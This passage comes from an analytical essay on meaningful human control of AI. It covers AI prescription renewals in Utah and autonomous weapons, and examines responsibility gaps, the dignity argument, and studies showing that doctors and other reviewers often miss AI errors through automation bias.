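Tracking also assumes that the relevant reasons determine which option to choose. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that they often don't. Someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither career is better, but that they aren't equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. More data wouldn't help, because there is no common unit for measuring the two careers.

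Kozlovski applies this to a program that recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, when there are good reasons for either choice. If the program's explanation is that A is younger, the doctor still can't tell B's family why age mattered more than the reasons in B's favour. Designers could have the program make no recommendation in such cases, but it might be of little use. They could also build in a rule for making the choice, but the doctor would have to understand the rule to defend it.

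This is a serious objection to the idea that a machine can calculate the right answer to every moral question, but it matters more in some cases than in others. Most prescription renewals aren't like the organ case, because a doctor can usually say whether a drug is still safe for a patient. Judging proportionality in war is much more like the organ case, because software can only apply a value judgement that somebody has already made.

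Somebody therefore has to be answerable for that judgement, but they don't necessarily have to make it again in each case. A hospital could publish a rule for allocating organs, with a lottery for cases the rule doesn't settle, and its directors could defend the rule to both families. A fixed rule for proportionality is harder to defend, because the value of destroying a tank can change within an hour. This gives commanders a reason to decide close to the time of the attack, or to restrict autonomous weapons to places where they expect no civilians.

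### Who pays and who is punished

The phrase "responsibility gap" covers questions that the law treats separately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. An injured patient may therefore be able to get compensation even if nobody deserves punishment.

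In medicine, a patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that a professional fell below the accepted standard of care. A product liability claim is made against the manufacturer, and in many countries the patient only has to show that the product was defective, not that anyone was careless. Product liability is often harder to apply to software that doctors use, because the manufacturer can argue that the doctor should have caught the error. That defence is much weaker if the software acted without a doctor.

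Utah relies mainly on a named doctor and insurance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription the AI renews goes out under a supervising doctor's licence. The companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money, and patients keep all their usual legal remedies. In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The office now says its contracts prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

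Nobody yet knows how well this will work in court. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in June 2026 that courts hadn't decided whether the AI company would also be responsible, mostly because nobody had asked them to. The question is becoming more pressing because Utah announced three more medical trials in October 2026, including one that lets AI prescribe acne treatments. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says the trials raise important questions about accountability.

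Insurance can pay victims without settling who was at fault. If software renews a million prescriptions a year and seriously injures 10 patients, a charge of $5 per renewal would provide $500,000 for each of them. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin propose something similar for self-driving cars, with a tax or compulsory insurance for everyone who uses them. This compensates victims, but a family that wants to know why the software failed to take an ulcer into account also needs an explanation.

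Victims of war are usually in a much weaker position. States are responsible for what their armed forces do, and Article 91 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a state that breaks the rules liable to pay compensation. This applies whether its forces used a rifle or an autonomous weapon. But victims can rarely enforce a claim themselves, and much depends on whether the state admits what happened.

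Commanders can be guilty of a war crime if they order one. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because a munition isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to rely on what the commander knew when launching it. A commander who sent a munition into a crowded town after reading that it couldn't recognise civilians could face prosecution, but an honest mistake about a well-tested weapon would probably not be a crime.

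International negotiators have tried to make such cases easier to trace. A 2025 draft text that Wood quotes would require the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. It would also require a responsible chain of command. Neither requirement, as quoted, obliges anyone to approve each attack.

### Overseers who take the blame without having control

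Having a person oversee an AI system can make responsibility look clearer than it is. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in automated systems and found that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

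One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators made mistakes partly because the designers had given them misleading information. Elish's evidence comes from a few detailed cases, so it shows how blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens.

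Kozlovski discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and says that arbitrarily naming the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition, because the driver must have suitable training and a realistic chance to act. The driver was looking at a phone and so deserved some blame, but investigators also criticised Uber for not addressing people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Prosecutors chose not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

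Utah's supervising doctors could end up in a similar position. The state says a doctor approves each renewal, either directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the software. If those doctors write the protocol, see the error reports and can stop the program, it is fair for them to answer for it. If the company writes the protocol and only uses a doctor's licence number to issue thousands of renewals, the doctor would mainly serve to protect the company.

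### A person behind each deployment

Requiring a person to approve every decision doesn't reliably make someone answerable for the result either. In an example that Kozlovski takes from Kevin Baum and colleagues, a manager, Herbert, rejects a job applicant because accredited software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to trust it and can't see how it reached its recommendation. He makes the final decision, but he doesn't deserve blame for the discrimination, can't explain it, and hasn't shown any prejudice. A doctor who approves an opaque recommendation, or an intelligence officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from a list, may be no more able to answer for the result.

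People also approved the strike on the school in Minab. No government was willing to say who had done what, and an extra approval wouldn't have changed that.

The argument from responsibility therefore supports making a named person answerable for each deployment more than it supports requiring a person to approve each decision. The named person needs to understand the system's likely errors, have the authority to refuse or stop its use, and know in advance that they will have to answer for it. The institution also has to keep records and let outsiders see enough of them to check that person's account. This argument justifies approval of individual decisions only when the approver would know something important that nobody could have known when the system was deployed, as may happen in judging whether an attack is proportionate.

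A deployment must also be small enough for one person to foresee what it might do. An officer can reasonably answer for a munition that searches one valley for an hour, but not for a thousand munitions that roam a country for a year. The same limit applies to a doctor whose licence covers software that renews prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs, since a doctor who knows how the software handles blood pressure tablets may not know how it handles blood thinners.

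## Whether a human should decide even when the machine is more accurate

Suppose a named officer answers for each deployment of an autonomous weapon, and the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The arguments from harm and responsibility would then give little reason to have a person approve each attack. Some critics would still object, because they think a machine that cannot understand what a life is worth should not decide to end one. Some philosophers make a similar claim about serious decisions in medicine.

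### The dignity argument

In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then its expert on unlawful killings, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they could obey the laws of war and save lives overall. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

Heyns thinks a person should deliberate before a killing and take responsibility for each death, which a machine can't do because it has no morality and can't die. Critics say that using autonomous weapons treats people like vermin, and Heyns says this description makes the weapons sound like a mechanised pesticide. The objection covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so it applies even when the weapon hits the right target.

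Heyns adds that human soldiers sometimes show mercy the law doesn't require, while a machine built to meet the legal minimum never would. This point is weaker, because engineers could make a weapon more cautious than the law demands. Heyns accepts that a robot could hold its fire until someone shot at it, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first.

The philosopher Peter Asaro bases a similar argument on law. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he separates whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well from whether it ought to make them. He argues that the laws of war require combatants to consider the lives at stake, and that no calculation can replace this. For example, civilians can lose their protection from attack by taking part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as taking part if it is likely to do enough harm, would do so directly,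 and is meant to help one side against the other. A man driving a truck towards the front might be taking shells to a gun crew or food to his parents, so an attacker has to interpret what he is doing.

Asaro compares this to the right to due process, which lets people question a rule and its application before someone who can understand their objection. On this view, no test score could justify automating the decision, and a person must judge whether lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case". The comparison with a court is imperfect because the truck driver gets no hearing whether a soldier or a machine decides to fire.

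Asaro quotes a 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross, who said that a robot could be programmed to behave more ethically and cautiously than a person but still thought that autonomous weapons would raise fundamental ethical issues. The Red Cross has since used the dignity argument, saying that the process behind a killing matters as well as the outcome.

### Moral judgement and the right reasons

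Purves, Jenkins and Strawser try to explain what a machine's decision lacks. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a summary by John Danaher, sets out their first argument:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as rules.
2. People cannot write it down as rules.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

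The second premise draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however carefully someone writes a moral code, there will be cases where following it mechanically seems wrong. A weapon's designers might program it to spare anyone who raises a white flag, then add an exception for soldiers still holding rifles. The exception would fail for a terrified recruit who surrenders but forgets to drop his rifle.

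The first premise is easier to doubt. Danaher points out that machine learning can infer patterns from examples, so nobody has to write out the moral code. Large language models have strengthened this objection since 2015, because they can discuss cases that no programmer foresaw. But a system that gives the same answers as a thoughtful person may not understand why they are right.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore also rely on their demand that soldiers kill for the right reasons. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier can get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a camera for a gun, misjudge what the facts justify, or judge correctly but shoot too late. They accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about facts and timing, but argue that even a very accurate machine would be like their sociopathic soldier, because it couldn't act for moral reasons.

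### Older weapons and ordinary soldiers

One reply is that bombs and mines don't understand the value of life either. Critics can answer that a person chooses whom to shoot with a gun, while an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. This answer is less convincing for mines, because nobody chooses who will step on one.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gives further examples, including the CAPTOR, a naval mine that fires a torpedo when it detects a submarine. He also mentions soldiers who don't know who is in an area but fire into it because the enemy may be hiding there. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) respond that such soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone. That is true, but an officer who launches a loitering munition understands it too.

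If an autonomous weapon is only a means by which its user kills, Sparrow's case for a ban in *Robots and respect* rests on a convention about what counts as respectful. Such conventions can matter a great deal. Many people regard leaving an enemy's body unburied as a serious insult, even though it doesn't hurt the dead soldier. But the case for a ban might weaken if people came to see autonomous weapons as no more insulting than artillery.

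Another reply is that human soldiers often kill from hatred or for revenge. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. On this view, concern about motives favours human soldiers only if we imagine ideal ones. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that the objection about reasons "cuts both ways".

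The people at risk may also care more about surviving than about who decides. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Many people living nearby would presumably choose the machine. Enemy soldiers might prefer it too. Skerker and colleagues note that an accurate weapon could give soldiers more assurance that they would be spared if they surrendered.

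Asaro would give soldiers the machine's assessment as advice and let them decide. This would avoid the dilemma if soldiers with the advice decided as accurately as the machine alone, but people sometimes override correct advice.

### A defence that does not idealise soldiers

Schwarz and Renic say the dignity argument doesn't require soldiers to be good. The laws of war were written for flawed human beings, who can at least understand vulnerability and the horror of a violent death. On this view, it matters that a machine can't understand these things, even if many soldiers ignore them.

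Skerker and colleagues turn this thought into an argument about rights. People normally have a right not to be killed. Soldiers give up part of that right when they enlist, so enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war may target them, and they gain the same permission in return. But they can give this permission only to someone capable of having duties, which requires understanding why another person's life matters. Skerker and colleagues think a machine can't understand this because it has no life of its own to value or lose.

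An enemy officer can't pass the permission to kill on to a machine either, just as an accountant who is allowed to see a client's financial records can't send them to another firm without her permission. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon therefore wrongs the soldiers it attacks, even if a human soldier could have killed them lawfully.

This argument requires only that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, whether or not they do, so it avoids the objection that real soldiers often have bad motives. A soldier who kills out of hatred could have considered the victim's life, which a machine could never do.

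The objection has other problems. Many soldiers are conscripts, and Skerker and colleagues set aside the more complicated argument about them. They also grant that an unsophisticated weapon may be only a means by which its user kills. Their objection therefore seems to apply to a future weapon that reliably obeys the laws of war, but not to a crude one that attacks radar transmitters. It would be strange if an army could avoid wronging enemy soldiers by making its weapons less able to distinguish between targets.

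### What accuracy cannot settle

The dignity argument supports a stronger conclusion than the harm argument. If human approval is needed only to prevent wrongful deaths, a sufficiently accurate machine can act without it. But if it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill at all, it is still wrong when the machine never makes a mistake.

Heller objects that the dignity argument would prohibit autonomous weapons even if they led to fewer civilian deaths. In Danaher's example, someone who treats the argument as absolute must accept 15 more wrong targets in every 100 attacks. Anyone who instead weighs dignity, as an important consideration, against others has to say how many deaths it is worth. Skerker and colleagues don't take a position on whether their objection outweighs the lives a weapon might save.

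People who don't share the moral premise are also hard to persuade. Asaro quotes the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman as saying that people simply accept it or they don't. Asaro replies that the laws of war already require human judgement. But those laws may assume human soldiers only because the people who wrote them had no other kind in mind.

Heyns's report to the United Nations is more cautious in its recommendations than its argument might suggest. It calls for a moratorium and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use the weapons in particular circumstances. This makes sense if the moral question is still open, but little sense if no use could ever be acceptable.

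### A patient's claim to a human decision

Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply when automated systems deny people healthcare. Susienka develops this idea using "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as persons. Susienka thinks that because doctors have duties to their own patients, they owe those patients this respect when the stakes are high, and must take responsibility for the decision themselves.

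Susienka also objects that AI judges patients by statistics about other people. This objection seems less convincing, because doctors do the same whenever they rely on a clinical trial. If a treatment has failed in 95% of similar patients, that is a good reason not to recommend it. The doctor should still ask whether this patient differs in some important way, but software can also be used to ask patients about such differences.

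In medicine, unlike in war, the patient can make the decision. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court found that a doctor should have told Nadine Montgomery, a pregnant woman with diabetes, about the risk of complications in a vaginal birth. She could then have chosen a caesarean. Consent protects patients from having a doctor's values imposed on them, as well as values built into a machine. Software that explained the options clearly and left the choice to the patient might protect consent better than a doctor who rushed the conversation.

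Patients also have a claim to an explanation when a decision goes against them. A patient who hears "your risk score was too high" has little to challenge, but one who hears "your kidney test in March was abnormal" can point out that a later test was normal. A program could provide this explanation, but the patient also needs to be able to reach someone with the power to change the decision.

Trust is less clearly a reason to insist on a human. Some patients might hide symptoms from a program they distrust, while others might tell it things they would be embarrassed to tell a doctor. Susienka accepts that people who have experienced biased treatment may prefer AI to decide. This suggests that patients should have a right to a human decision but be able to waive it. The target of a weapon has no chance to waive such a right.

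The claim is also stronger for refusals than for approvals. A patient who gets a prescription renewed by Doctronic's software has probably lost nothing morally important, as long as the drug is safe, but one who is refused may reasonably want a doctor to look at the case.

### Technical readings and choices about values

Heyns observes that people mostly let machines decide matters of mechanical observation, such as whether a tennis ball was out, and not matters that require a serious value judgement, such as a court case. Medicine involves both kinds of decision. Whether a scan shows bleeding in the brain is a technical question, and later tests can often confirm the answer. If software answers it more accurately than a radiologist, using its answer does not seem to disrespect the patient.

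Whether to continue chemotherapy, however, depends partly on what the patient values. Suppose it would probably give her two more months but leave her too ill to attend her daughter's wedding. She could reasonably stop treatment, while another patient with the same scan and prognosis could reasonably continue. Software can estimate how long each patient will live, but it can't determine the right choice from the medical facts alone.

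Technical readings can contain value judgements too. Susienka gives the example of a bank that designs its software to avoid risky borrowers, even though this means turning away some reliable ones. Medical software involves similar choices. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 patients have cancer. On one setting, the software finds nine of the cancers and raises 100 false alarms. On a stricter setting, it finds seven and raises 20. The stricter setting produces 23 mistakes instead of 101, but misses two more cancers.

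Somebody has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies to accept for each additional cancer found. A hospital can make that choice once, after consulting patients, and then let the software read each scan. Under the argument from human judgement, people must therefore set this trade-off and patients must choose their treatment, but a doctor doesn't need to approve every reading.

Separating technical tasks from other judgements is less useful in war. Recognising a tank is a technical task, unlike judging proportionality, but when a weapon attacks as soon as it recognises a tank, that recognition leads directly to someone's death. Asaro would therefore require a human decision however reliable the recognition was.

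### Whether approving the output is enough

Requiring a person to approve each decision may not satisfy the dignity argument. Asaro says the person must also have enough time, training and information, and must be accountable for the decision. Someone who only presses a button to confirm targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". Schwarz and Renic describe people using targeting software to authorise as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. At that rate, even if every target were lawful, nobody would have thought seriously about the people who would die.

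Susienka makes a similar point about doctors and judges. A doctor who merely passes on a program's conclusion hasn't taken responsibility for applying it to the particular patient. Susienka also doubts that letting people override the program would help much, because institutions that adopt AI to save time pressure people to accept its output.

The requirement in the rights argument from Skerker and colleagues seems easier to meet. If only the capacity for moral reasoning matters, an officer who approves a target without thinking still has it. The argument allows for soldiers who are hateful, so it can't easily be used against one who is careless. Its defenders could add that the officer must have a real opportunity to use that capacity. Armies would then have to provide time and information, but wouldn't have to guarantee good motives.

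It is also unclear how specific the decision must be. Heyns asks for a human "somewhere" to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each death. A commander who studies a valley, knows that the tank crews there will die and launches a munition might meet this standard without knowing which tanks the munition will hit. Asaro requires a considered decision about each use of force, which is harder to meet in this way.

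When a patient may lose a life-saving treatment, meaningful approval would probably require a doctor to read the records and talk to the patient before deciding. That takes far longer than clicking "accept". A hospital that let reliable software read routine scans without a doctor's approval could give its doctors more time for these conversations.

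## Whether people catch the machine's errors in time

The harm argument depends on oversight being a workable safeguard. Case-by-case review may not be one, because people who check a machine's work often miss errors they would have avoided if they had worked alone.

The main reason people miss a machine's errors is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can cause omission errors, where people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a nurse overlooks a patient's sepsis because no alarm went off. It can also cause commission errors, where people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a nurse gives ten times the usual dose because the screen recommends it.

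### Notice, understand, judge, intervene

To stop an error, a reviewer has to notice that an output needs a closer look, understand what it is based on, judge whether it is wrong, and intervene before it does harm. An error gets through if any of these steps fails. A doctor who managed each step 90% of the time would stop only about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

People need time and attention to notice errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Officers reportedly spent only slightly longer, 20 seconds, on each man marked by Lavender.

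To understand an output, the reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine. Suppose a doctor reviews a prescription renewal by reading the answers the patient typed into the software. If the patient left out a recent stomach ulcer, the doctor is no more likely to detect it than the software was. Making a phone call or checking hospital records might reveal the ulcer, but either takes longer than reading the answers.

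Checking a machine's decisions takes skill, but institutions usually automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. This applies to subtle errors of the kind the machine was supposed to prevent, but not to every error. A junior doctor who reads scans less accurately than the software can still see that a scan belongs to the wrong patient.

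A person needs both authority and time to intervene in a machine's error. Suppose a munition dives at a target 1,000 metres away at 50 metres per second, reaching it in 20 seconds. If the video reaches the operator two seconds late, the operator takes 10 seconds to recognise a mistake, and the abort command takes another three to work, there are five seconds to spare. If the munition flies twice as fast, it hits the target before the command takes effect. An insulin pump allows more time to intervene, because a user who notices an excessive dose can still eat some sugar, even though they can't remove the insulin.

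The power to intervene isn't enough if the reviewer is exhausted or doesn't care. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that an effective overseer also needs self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. An institution can give a reviewer a stop button on the first day, but it has to keep them motivated through months in which nothing goes wrong.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

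In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how easily a wrong suggestion sways a radiologist. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and scored each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting scores, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

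The least experienced radiologists scored 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

The figures probably don't match what happens in a hospital. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so it's unclear how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misread without one. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep software that was wrong in 30% of cases. But radiologists don't necessarily do better in practice, since people who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it.

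In a newer experiment with a better comparison, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 test mammograms and raised a false alarm in another 14.

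When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. The typical reader found about 10 of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed readers looked at these cases less often and for a shorter time, which helps to explain the drop. Many of the errors therefore seem to begin with how readers look at the image, and telling radiologists to use their own judgement won't help much if they have hardly looked at the tumour.

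Experts may be better than inexperienced readers at rejecting an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

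One possible reason is that a false alarm shows the reader where to look, and an expert who looks there can see that nothing is wrong, whereas a missed tumour leaves the reader with no marked spot to check. If so, a reviewer will be a better safeguard against software that recommends too much treatment than against software that wrongly reports a patient as healthy. The groups were small, though, and Dratsch's experts did follow many wrong scores.

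### Whether explanations help

An obvious remedy is to make the software explain its output, so that the reviewer can see when its reasoning is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. They each saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

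One of the biased models, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have concluded that the model was estimating the patient's age instead of analysing the lungs.

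Few clinicians seem to have caught the biased model's errors. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps' effect on the biased model's results was small enough to be due to chance.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's conclusion, but not why. Language models can give reasons in words, which ought to be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 is an old model, but it made enough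 errors to test whether the radiologists would catch them.

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The ranked list of diagnoses was the riskiest format. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it in 63% to 80% of readings, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. This is surprising because doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

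Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of readings, and those who saw a single diagnosis did so about as often. Some of the benefit may have come from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single answer (75%). Some benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, so the reasoning probably helps, but perhaps more by persuading doctors to accept right answers than by exposing wrong ones.

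### Trained doctors and language models

Most of these experiments tested doctors who had no special training in using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

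Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the doctors' scores on those cases must have fallen by about 28 points. Nobody had told the doctors to rely on ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

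But a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion hasn't necessarily followed it, because a hard case can mislead a person and a machine in the same way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

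When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who hadn't seen it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, more than two-thirds of these matching errors would probably have occurred without the assistant's suggestion. Experiments without this comparison can therefore make automation bias look worse than it is. Doctors also included the right diagnosis in their top three more often with the assistant (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%). One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

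*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial in real clinics, also provides some reassuring evidence. Researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors kept thinking for themselves, although it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had made a serious mistake.

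### Losing the skill to check

Even a good reviewer may get worse with time. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, looked at doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible adenomas. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors carried out *without* AI before and after that change.

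Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* reports how often 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies' experience, found adenomas when working without AI. They found at least one in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At that rate, they would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000.

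The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients could have differed, for instance, though HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI still predicted lower detection in an analysis that included patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the software's prompts. The period after the change lasted only about three months, which seems a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma.

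Either explanation is a problem for case-by-case review, because a reviewer's second opinion is less useful if regular use of the machine makes the reviewer less able or less inclined to look for its errors. The effect could be worse for young doctors, who might never learn to do the task alone. Hospitals could have doctors do some of their work without AI to keep in practice. But numerous trials have found that AI increases the detection of adenomas, as Scimex notes, so doctors might miss more growths on the days they work without it.

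### Experiments on threats and targets

The military evidence is thinner and comes mostly from civilians in simulations. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, rapidly showed people images of possible targets and asked them to identify each as an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their judgement in most cases where it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, which is no better than chance.

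Someone who is right 70% of the time should usually change their answer when a robot that is right 90% of the time disagrees. The participants' mistake was to treat the robot as reliable without evidence that it was. They also couldn't check the target again, so they had only their memory of a brief image to weigh against the robot's answer. An officer who hurries through a list of names may be in a similar position, with a machine's confident label and little independent information.

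Trust also depends on what people know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them revise their answers after advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little experience were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to targeting software could therefore make army officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

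Neither experiment tested trained officers with real targeting software. Officers have expertise that the public lacks, and they might take more care when the deaths are real. But relying on this is risky, because trained and experienced doctors in the later medical trials also followed wrong advice about serious illnesses. Officers also often get no reliable feedback. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong man may never find out who he was, whereas a radiologist who accepts a wrong reading may learn about it when the patient returns with a tumour.

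### Policies that assume review works

Many governments have nevertheless made human review their main safeguard. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should supervise government algorithms, for example in courts, policing and welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None concerns weapons, but Green's criticism applies to any institution that relies on a person to correct a machine.

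The first part of the criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions does little if an agency can avoid it by having someone click "approve". Discretion doesn't help much if officials use it badly. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk-assessment programs that recommended releasing defendants before trial. Their decisions were also often harsher for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same risk score.

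Green finds that none of the documents define "meaningful" review precisely, though they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant evidence themselves. But many officials are already free to disagree and still make poor corrections. Explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even when people are told to check the machine's output.

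The second part of the criticism is that requiring review can make a bad system look acceptable. In the 2016 Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that there is no reason to use the program if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court can't defend its use by saying the sentence would have been the same without it.

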